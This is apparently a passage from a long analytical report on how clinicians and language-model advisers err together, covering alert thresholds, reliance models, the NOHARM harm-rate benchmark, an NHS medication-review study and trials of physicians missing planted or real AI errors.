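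|---|---|---|
| **Alerts per month** | 7 | 49 |
| **Correct alerts** | 39 | 154 |
| **False alerts** | 33 | 340 |
| **Missed cases** | 166 | 51 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 54% | 31% |
| **Sensitivity** | 19% | 75% |

The more sensitive setting finds 115 more cases and gives 307 more false alerts, or 2.7 for every extra case. It is the better choice if missing a case is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alert, provided the team can respond to 49 alerts a month. That may be manageable if ward doctors check each patient first, but the team may prefer seven a month if each alert leads straight to a consultation with a scarce specialist.

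The threshold rule needs a true probability, and a program's score may not be one. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model that gives intensive care patients a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the alert threshold at 0.47, the score that gave the best F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value but does not account for how harmful each kind of error is. Only 25.1% of the resulting alerts were correct, whereas at least 47% would have been if the scores had been true probabilities.

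At that setting, the alert would catch about 7 of the 28 deteriorations expected in 1,000 cases, miss 21 and give 22 false warnings. A hospital that considers a missed deterioration ten times as bad as a false alarm should set the alert threshold much lower. Language models pose a similar difficulty because their written warnings often come with no probability. A hospital can still check a sample of each type of warning and switch off any type whose positive predictive value is below *H* / (*H* + *B*).

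Estimating *H* is difficult because a false alert does harm beyond the time it takes to close. Much of that harm is alert fatigue, which grows with the number of alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or about five seconds each. If those five seconds were the only harm and a correct alert prevented harm equal to one hour's work, an alert would be worth showing even if only one in 700 were right. Following that rule would overwhelm clinicians with warnings.

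Pauker and Kassirer later added a third option, which can reduce this burden. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between. A checker could likewise stay silent, interrupt, or ask a question. For Berg, the best response may be to ask whether she still takes simvastatin, since the answer settles the matter in a few seconds.

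Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, think few doctors use the method mainly because it requires them to put a number on every harm. They suggest starting from the probability instead. In their example, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. The researchers judge that it is not, and would wait. Doctors can often make this kind of comparison even when they could not say how bad either outcome is on its own.

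Some alerts predict an event, such as a blood clot, that treatment may or may not prevent. For these, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the risk above which treatment is worth giving by dividing the treatment's harm by the share of events it prevents. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 1% of patients and prevents 20% of clots, and that this harm is as bad as a clot. The threshold is then a 5% risk of a clot. If the treatment prevents only 5% of clots, the threshold is 20%. For a patient who considers the treatment's harm twice as bad as a clot, the threshold doubles. When an alert should appear therefore depends on the treatment and the patient's wishes as well as the software.

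All these calculations assume that clinicians act on the advice. In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, 28 of 382 drug alerts were relevant, or one for every 12.6 irrelevant alerts. But physicians followed only 13 of the 28. If the other 15 did no good, then for the alerts to be worthwhile, each one followed had to do at least 27 times as much good as an irrelevant alert did harm, rather than 12.6 times. The rule also assumes that the absence of an alert does no harm, which was not true for the medical students in the prescribing experiment.

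### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, makes reliance part of the calculation. In this model, published in August 2026, a wrong recommendation causes an error only if the nurse follows it. If *A* is the AI's accuracy, then

error = reliance × (1 − *A*)

Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the advice, and Tajima estimates it as

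reliance = 0.471 + 0.201*A* − 0.20*E* + 0.20*C* + 0.10*AE* + 0.10*AC*

Here *E* is the nurse's experience in years divided by ten, and *C* is the complexity of the task, from 0 for low to 1 for high. Nurses rely on the AI more when it is more accurate and when the task is harder, and less when they have more experience. For a novice (*E* = 0) on a complex task (*C* = 1), the formula reduces to 0.671 + 0.301*A*. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the novice follows it in about 88% of cases. The error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%.

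Tajima then works backwards from a target to the lowest accuracy that meets it:

| | Error under 10% | Error under 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice, complex task** | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| **Ten years' experience, simple task** | 0.81 | 0.54 |

For novices, the required AI accuracy depends mostly on the chosen target error rate. If they followed every recommendation, the AI would need an accuracy of 0.90 to meet a 10% target and 0.80 to meet a 20% target. The model of reliance lowers these figures by only one or two percentage points. The targets are illustrative, and Tajima did not base them on any study of what patients or nurses would accept.

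The data behind the formula also come from a task unlike nursing. Tajima fitted the first two coefficients to nine data points from three experiments, in which 3,502 people recruited online used a program's predictions to guess whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Tajima set the other four coefficients by judgment, guided by earlier research. The experiments measured reliance mainly as agreement with the program, so they also counted people who would have given the same answer without it. Tajima recommends using the thresholds to compare users and tasks, not as exact requirements.

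The main model assumes that nurses follow right and wrong advice equally often, and this assumption affects the required accuracy more than the coefficients do. In a variant, Tajima lets nurses catch some of the wrong advice. If this halves the errors that come from following wrong advice, the accuracy needed to keep a novice's error rate under 20% falls from 0.78 to 0.52. Changing all four coefficients set by judgment at once, within a wide range that kept their assumed directions, usually gave a required accuracy between 0.71 and 0.80.

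The main model also assumes that a nurse who rejects the AI's advice is always right, which implies that nurses would be safest if they never used the system. Tajima corrects for this in a second model, in which nurses who reject the advice can be wrong. This changes little for novices on complex tasks, because they seldom reject advice. Even if their own judgment is right only 60% of the time, the AI accuracy needed for an error rate under 10% rises from 0.89 to 0.92.

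In the model, however, experienced nurses doing simple tasks under-rely on the AI, rejecting even perfect advice 43% of the time. If their own judgment is right 80% of the time, they will be wrong in 8.6% of cases even with a perfect AI. If it is right 70% of the time or less, no improvement in the AI's accuracy can bring their error rate below 10%.

### The accuracy of clinician and system together

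Tajima's second model still has a single figure for reliance. Clinicians may well follow right advice more often than wrong advice, so a fuller formula needs five quantities:

- *a* is the share of recommendations that are right.
- *f*₁ is the chance that the clinician follows a right recommendation.
- *f*₀ is the chance that the clinician follows a wrong one.
- *h*₁ is the clinician's unaided accuracy in cases where the system is right.
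- *h*₀ is the clinician's unaided accuracy in cases where the system is wrong.

When the recommendation is right, the final decision is right if the clinician follows it. If the clinician sets it aside, which happens with probability 1 − *f*₁, the decision is still right with probability *h*₁. Together these give *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*h*₁. When the recommendation is wrong, the decision can be right only if the clinician rejects the advice and then finds a right answer alone, which has probability (1 − *f*₀)*h*₀. Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives the joint accuracy:

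*a*[*f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*h*₁] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*₀)*h*₀

Suppose that a system is right 90% of the time and clinicians follow 80% of its right advice. On their own, they are right in 85% of the cases that the system gets right and 60% of those that it gets wrong, which tend to be harder. If they follow half of the wrong advice, the joint accuracy is

0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85) + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.873 + 0.030 = 0.903

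If clinicians follow 80% of the wrong advice, the second part falls to 0.012 and the joint accuracy is 0.885. With the same software, they make 18 more wrong decisions per 1,000 cases.

These clinicians would be right 82.5% of the time without the system, so it helps them in both cases. But the system alone is right 90% of the time, and having a clinician review its advice improves on this only if *f*₀ is below 0.55. Above that, clinicians introduce more errors than they correct, so patients would get more right decisions without the review. This is not a reason to remove the clinician, because the calculation counts all errors as equal and the few that clinicians catch might be the deadliest.

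The formula also gives a minimum accuracy for a system that is supposed to help. Compared with working alone, clinicians gain when right advice replaces a mistake of theirs, and lose when wrong advice replaces a right answer. The system helps if

*a* *f*₁(1 − *h*₁) > (1 − *a*) *f*₀*h*₀

With the other numbers unchanged, a system has to be right more than 71% of the time if clinicians follow half of its wrong advice, and more than 80% if they follow four-fifths of it. Better clinicians need a more accurate system, because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct. If *h*₁ is 95% instead of 85%, the two minimums rise to 88% and 92%.

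Tajima's table, by contrast, sets higher requirements for novices. Tajima's criterion is whether total errors stay below a fixed limit, while the criterion in this calculation is whether the system improves on the clinician. The Australian dermatologists gave answers that fit the second criterion, since they set higher requirements for a tool they would use themselves than for one used by non-specialists.

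Telling clinicians to be more sceptical may not help. If a warning about AI errors reduces the share of advice they follow by 10 percentage points, for right and wrong advice alike, then in the example *f*₁ falls to 0.7, *f*₀ falls to 0.4, and joint accuracy drops from 0.903 to about 0.896. Nine in ten recommendations are right, so rejecting more of everything does more harm than good. Clinicians have to get better at distinguishing wrong advice from right advice.

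The formula assumes that clinicians who reject advice are as accurate as they would have been without it. In practice, those who reject right advice may be the ones who have misunderstood the case. If only one answer is right and rejecting the advice means choosing another, rejecting right advice is always a mistake, so *h*₁ in the joint formula must be zero for those cases. The example suits decisions with several acceptable answers, such as Berg's treatment, where the doctor could either change the antibiotic or pause simvastatin.

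If following wrong advice does twice as much damage as following right advice prevents, the right-hand side of the inequality doubles. The minimum accuracy in the original example rises from 71% to 83% when clinicians follow half of the wrong advice, and from 80% to 89% when they follow four-fifths of it. A hospital can estimate *a* from old cases before it buys a system, but it has to observe how its own clinicians respond to wrong advice to learn *f*₀.

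## How often do current language models give harmful clinical advice?

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) estimated how badly patients could suffer if a doctor followed an AI system's advice exactly. Most tests of medical AI instead count correct answers, often to exam questions, so a wrong answer about a harmless rash can lower the score as much as a missed heart attack. In the July 2026 version of the study, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the safest of 24 systems and 24.6% for the least safe. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

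### How experts graded the advice

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies without seeing the patient. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to hide the patients' identities. They kept much of the irrelevant detail and uncertainty that exam questions usually leave out.

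For each case, they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Eight language models suggested good and bad options, and physicians checked the 4,249 left after duplicates were removed. Three physicians then independently rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor should not, so recommending it is an error of commission. Recommending or leaving out an option rated 4 to 6 does not count as an error.

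The two ends of the scale mark potential severe harm, either from leaving out an action rated 9 or from taking an action rated 1. Unless all three physicians called the harm severe, it counted as moderate at most. They considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue treatment, and her doctor asked whether she could. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and its answer was graded as having no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her drugs to prevent a reaction and then infusing the next dose more slowly. Even this weaker answer sounded cautious, because it also advised warning her that the next reaction could be worse.

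Language models graded each answer by matching it to the physicians' ratings. They agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

### Results for models released in 2026

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the July results for each system. The table shows a selection, along with the result for doing nothing at all:

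| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| **AMBOSS LiSA** (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
| **OpenEvidence** (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 8.9% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 9.0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 13.6% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 15.6% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 24.6% |
| **No action** | 37% |

The clinical tools search medical literature before they answer. The four that Wu and colleagues tested had the lowest rates, and the differences among them could be due to chance.

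These figures replace those of the first version, published in December 2025, which covered 31 models. In that version, the worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and omissions made up 76.6% of errors. The two versions compared different sets of models, so the higher maximum in July does not show that models have become more dangerous. The December version also found only a moderate correlation between safety and scores on existing benchmarks, so a hospital cannot rely on those scores to choose the safest model.

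Wu and colleagues tested models on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and they warn that their rates describe these selected cases, not events in real clinics. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore go further than the evidence when they conclude that even the best general model gives potentially dangerous answers to health questions almost one time in ten. The grading in the test was also strict, and the grader often counted an omission when an answer implied a necessary action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

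The severe-harm rate can also make a system that recommends too much look better than it is, because a useless blood test rated 5 does not add to the rate. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found that the tests and referrals language models recommended in 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. However, longer answers do not explain the ranking of the models, which hardly changed when Wu and colleagues penalized length in their overall score.

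The clinical tools' advantage in NOHARM may not hold for other kinds of question. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. In realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on 100 questions from physicians, where the grading covered safety as well as correctness.

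The wording of the instructions also affects how often models give harmful advice. When a team led by Mount Sinai in New York gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions, the models made potentially harmful choices in 16.6% of responses. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that brief safety reminders cut this rate to 10.1%. In NOHARM, asking for complete advice improved the performance of general models but worsened that of clinical tools, perhaps because developers had already tuned the tools' instructions.

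Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, updated in October 2026, covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which NOHARM's main comparison does not include, but it tests a narrower task. Each model reads a summary of a synthetic patient and decides whether the patient needs prompt attention. Of the 900 patients, 640 have a serious problem. The penalty for missing one is seven times the penalty for needlessly escalating a harmless case.

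Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 73.5 out of 100, but its lead over Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. The leading group missed at most about 10% of serious cases and escalated roughly 20% to 40% of harmless ones. The NOHARM rates are still needed because a model can flag the right patient but recommend a dangerous treatment.

The leaderboard's history also gives reason to be cautious about answer keys. Its developers reviewed the medical literature and judged that about two-thirds of the answers their earlier scoring had penalized were safe. Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the first version of the leaderboard but last in NOHARM's main comparison. The new key also has a weakness, because two of the models being tested, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote the literature reference it is based on.

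### A medication reviewer on real NHS records

Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on the records of real patients in north-west England. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, so their error rates do not describe the newest models. From a test set of 200,000 adults they selected 300, of whom 100 matched known prescribing dangers, 100 were similarly complex but matched none, and 100 came from the remaining patients. Of the 300, 23 were excluded because their data were poor.

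One experienced clinician assessed all 277 remaining patients and found that 206 needed a change in their medication or monitoring. The model had flagged all 206. It correctly identified every problem in 121 of them and also proposed the right remedy for 71 of those 121. It correctly cleared 59 of the 71 patients who needed no change. The model's reviews were therefore fully correct for 130 patients, the 46.9% mentioned earlier.

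The sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 83.1% are probably too favorable, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging each patient. When the researchers ran the model again, it repeated a warning 96.4% of the time but cleared a previously cleared patient only 62.9% of the time. They calculate that a new run would match the clinician's verdicts in about 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician had seen. They attribute the gap to the displayed answer's influence on the clinician.

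The researchers found 178 failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting despite uncertainty** | 51 | Pausing methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
| **Ignoring the patient's circumstances** | 49 | Restarting four kinds of heart drug in a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them |
| **Misunderstanding normal practice** | 30 | Treating two strengths of one drug as a mistake, although together they made up the intended dose |
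| **Wrong facts** | 25 | Listing an opioid as an ingredient of a heart drug |
| **Right goal, unsafe steps** | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Only 14% of the failures came from wrong facts, so access to a drug reference would not have prevented most of them. Better instructions might not have helped either, because the researchers had told the model that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose, and it still flagged such combinations as errors. But they had also told it to recommend decisive action, which may have made it overconfident, and it had no free-text notes, where a patient's wishes might be recorded.

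A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if a doctor followed the advice without review, 43.5% would cause mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. In the one case that could have caused severe harm, the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, in a 76-year-old woman without establishing why she was taking it. Reviews of long-term medication may offer fewer chances to do severe harm than the specialist questions in NOHARM.

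### How one model can have several error rates

An error rate depends on what researchers count. Suppose a model advises on 100 consultations, two for each of 50 patients, and makes five recommendations each time. Ten of its 500 recommendations (2%) are harmful, and they occur in ten different consultations (10%) and affect nine patients (18%). The model also leaves out one necessary action in each of 20 consultations, four of which already contain a harmful recommendation. Altogether, these errors affect 22 patients (44%).

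| Unit | Harmful recommendations only | Omissions included |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | 10 of 500 (2%) | 30 of 520 (5.8%) |
| **Consultation** | 10 of 100 (10%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| **Patient** | 9 of 50 (18%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |

A company could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate for a model that fails 44% of patients. The bottom row is higher because each patient has two chances to receive bad advice. The total in the top right cell includes the 20 missing actions as well as the 500 recommendations.

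The NHS study shows the same effect with real records. The model was wrong about whether any change was needed for only 4.3% of patients, but its review was not fully correct for 53.1%. In repeated runs that were scored automatically, about 31% of the problems it listed were wrong, and it missed about 43% of the problems on the clinician's list.

These differences matter when a hospital compares a model's error rate with an error limit. A limit of 5% per recommendation is much looser than a limit of 5% per patient, especially for patients who take many drugs. The 7.8% rate of harmful advice in the Kenyan clinics is per encounter, so it cannot be compared directly with a rate per recommendation.

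### Why clinicians cannot override an omission

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how to treat a patient's pneumonia. The chatbot recommends doxycycline at the right dose but does not mention measuring the patient's oxygen level, which is dangerously low. The doctor can accept, modify or override the doxycycline recommendation, but none of these adds the missing oxygen measurement. If the doctor accepts, a log will record only that the doctor followed good advice.

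To correct the omission, she has to think of the measurement herself. An answer that looks complete may make this less likely, just as the lack of a warning from the software made students in the prescribing experiment less likely to notice a dangerous drug.

Rejecting bad advice therefore offers limited protection. If doctors rejected every severely harmful recommendation in NOHARM but added nothing of their own, more than 80% of the severe errors would remain. The share of errors that rejection leaves in place depends on the task. Among the 85 NHS patients whose problems the model identified only partly correctly, its only errors in 28 cases were omissions. In the other 57, it listed at least one incorrect problem, which a clinician could reject.

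A second model can supply some of what the first leaves out. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's answer, the result was on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model revised its own. But adding reviewers did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model giving the final answer.

Doctors can also fill gaps in a model's advice, though they leave out good advice themselves. In the December version of NOHARM, the best models scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians. The July version includes a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but those plans still scored lower than the plans of many AI systems working alone.

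The physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended, but they also included some that it had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. The physicians may have lost some points because the strict grading also penalized them for not writing down necessary steps they took for granted.

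## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Physicians often miss a language model's mistakes, even after a course on how to check its answers. In the main trial on this question, errors planted in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. Physicians also fail to use good advice, so hospitals need to know how common each failure is and what causes it.

### A trial with planted errors

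Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and conventional reference sources if they wished.

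Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
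|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| **First-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases with wrong advice, they lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

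Both groups had the same training, cases and access to ChatGPT, so the comparison isolates the effect of the errors. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice. Suppose physicians scored 85% on the three altered cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 70% on their own, the wrong advice lowered their score by 13 points, and the other 15 points came from losing the right advice. If they would have scored 85% on their own, the wrong advice caused the whole 28-point drop. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulated study in which wrong AI advice pushed health professionals below their unaided accuracy, so at least some of the drop is probably real harm.

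The trial also does not show whether the training helped. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, every participant had been trained. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The system was wrong in half of the cases, an error rate few hospitals would accept. The high rate may have made the participants more alert, since anyone who caught one error had reason to look for more. If so, the same physicians might miss more errors in ordinary use. The average drop in score also depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If only one of the six cases had contained an error, the same behavior would have lowered the average score by less than 5 points.

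Planted errors may also be in easier cases than a model's own errors. Models tend to fail on unusual or confusing cases, where doctors are also likely to struggle, but a researcher can put a mistake into a case that most doctors would solve. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice misleads trained physicians, but a hospital cannot use the 14 points to predict how many errors its own doctors will miss.

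Radiologists have shown an even larger effect with a different kind of tool. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

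Another study in the same review tested omissions and did measure unaided performance. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. Where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had reacted similarly when the software gave no warning. The breast-screening study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

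### Mistakes that the model made itself

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses, with no planted errors. The doctors saw its suggestions in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random. The other 120 show how often doctors make the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its advice.

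The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion:

| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion wrong** | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
| **Suggestion right** | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |

Physicians gave the model's wrong diagnosis 57% of the time when they saw it and 40% of the time when it was hidden, so seeing the suggestion accounts for only about 17 of the 57 points. A study without hidden suggestions would have reported all 57% as adopted. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance, since the plausible range after adjustment runs from 3 points lower to 37 points higher.

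Seeing a suggestion raised the physicians' agreement with it by roughly 17 points whether it was right or wrong, which gives no sign that they could tell right advice from wrong. When they saw the suggestions, they agreed with 82% of the right ones and 57% of the wrong ones, but the gap was almost as wide when they could not see them, because their own knowledge already favored the right diagnoses. With only 13 physicians, this result is only suggestive.

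The assistant was still useful. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the share of consultations in which at least one was right rose from 62.3% without the assistant to 74.6% with it. Some of that gain may be because the physicians without the assistant could not look anything up. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Almost all of the benefit came from difficult cases. Accuracy with the assistant was 44 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers defined a case as hard if the unassisted physicians had done badly on it, so a case on which they were merely unlucky would count as hard and make the assistant look better. Still, a drop in easy cases is plausible, because a physician who already has the right answer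 can only make it wrong by changing it.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial, posted on the preprint server medRxiv, that looked for errors in documents about real patients. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children at a pediatric emergency department to receive either a standard discharge document or one that a language model had drafted and a doctor had checked. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

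Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model expanded wrongly. In a hypothetical example, a note says a child's oxygen level was normal "on RA", meaning room air, and the model expands this to "rheumatoid arthritis". The doctor who wrote the note knows what it meant and may miss the mistake, but the next doctor could take it as a diagnosis.

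The doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors (55%). They caught 82% of the invented statements but only 27% of the other kind of error, so a hospital that tested only for invented statements would overestimate how well its doctors check drafts. The doctors edited the drafts often, but a doctor can rewrite half a page and still leave a wrong abbreviation in place. Families understood the AI-assisted documents as well as the standard ones. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, so the missed errors, though common, were apparently not dangerous, at least in this one department.

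### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

A clinician who misses an error at first might still discover it from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The system only labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a treatment. It was not a chatbot and gave no explanations, and its labels were meaningless.

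Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, half with each label. For each one, the physician decided whether to give an experimental drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works equally well for all | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovery with the drug** | 70% | 70% |
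| **Recovery without it** | 20% | 70% |
| **Share treated: "highly sensitive"** | 89% | 78% |
| **Share treated: "lowly sensitive"** | 56% | 37% |
| **Rated effectiveness: "highly sensitive"** | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| **Rated effectiveness: "lowly sensitive"** | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| **Correct rating for both groups** | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions helped to hide the error. They gave the drug to more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so more of those patients recovered. Based on the treatment rates, the expected number of recoveries was about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. A physician who counted recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients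 untreated.

The second experiment gave physicians a fairer chance to learn. On average, they left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and those patients recovered as often as the treated ones. Yet the physicians still rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for this group, missing both that the labels meant nothing and that the drug did not work.

Physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or who viewed AI more positively in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than others, although Vinas and colleagues had expected them to. If the result holds more widely, asking staff how much they trust a system will not identify those most likely to follow its errors.

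Vinas and colleagues discuss a more favorable interpretation. Doctors learn to follow tested classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. These participants knew nothing about the disease and had no warning that the system might be unreliable, so it was sensible to defer to it at first. But this explains the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

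The experiments do not show that labels are more misleading when attributed to AI. No group saw the same labels attributed to a human expert, and members of the public had made similar mistakes in an earlier version that did not describe the classification as AI-based. Real patients also have histories, test results and more than two possible treatments, but doctors seldom get such immediate feedback in practice.

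### Good advice that physicians did not use

The best-known evidence of under-reliance comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases using either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

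The physicians may have rejected correct diagnoses, but some may also have asked poor questions and so never seen the answers GPT-4 could have given. Goh and colleagues proposed both explanations but, as Sánchez notes, tested neither. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit of up to 8 points.

A second trial by Goh's group found a clearer benefit for decisions about treatment and further tests. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked on five cases that revealed information in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, against 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the physicians using it did about as well as the model.

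The physicians using GPT-4 also took almost two minutes longer per case. The extra time does not explain their higher scores, because a 5.4-point gain remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Adjusting for the length of the answers reduced the gain to 3.7 points. The scoring gave credit for good actions and did not penalize wrong ones, which favored longer lists of options. In a separate assessment, the model did not reduce the share of dangerous answers: 7.7% of those written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could have caused severe harm.

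The results of later trials vary. The Madrid physicians did about as well as their assistant did alone, while the physicians with access to GPT-5.4 in the NOHARM study still scored below many AI systems. As models improve, physicians who only partly use them miss more good advice, so under-reliance does more harm even if physicians' behavior stays the same.

Physicians can also remove good material when they edit a draft. In a South Korean study summarized in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a language model. On a five-point scale for completeness, the notes written without the model scored 4.03. The model's drafts scored 4.34 before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterward. The decrease is small, and a physician may have good reasons to shorten a note.

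The same physician can rely on a model too much in some cases and too little in others. She may accept a confident wrong diagnosis in an unfamiliar case but dismiss a correct one that conflicts with her first impression. Trials that report only an average score cannot show this, because the gains and losses partly cancel out. To detect it, researchers have to record the model's advice in each case and what the physician thought before seeing it.

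### Why do errors get through?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, but few experiments with language models have tested them directly.

Fluent wording is perhaps the most intuitive reason clinicians miss a model's errors, since people may take good writing as a sign of good content. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons in Germany, who each read four research summaries written by GPT-5. Half of the summaries made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 true summaries they rated and 23 of the 40 false ones. They gave true and false summaries almost the same marks for structure and grammar.

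Yesil concludes that polished prose misled the physicians. The study does not show this, because it included no badly written summaries for comparison. The physicians may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the false claims, however they were worded. Summaries they would act on got higher marks for structure, but readers may judge a text better organized because they believe it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most research has measured whether a model's diagnosis is right and neglected how its explanation influences the physician.

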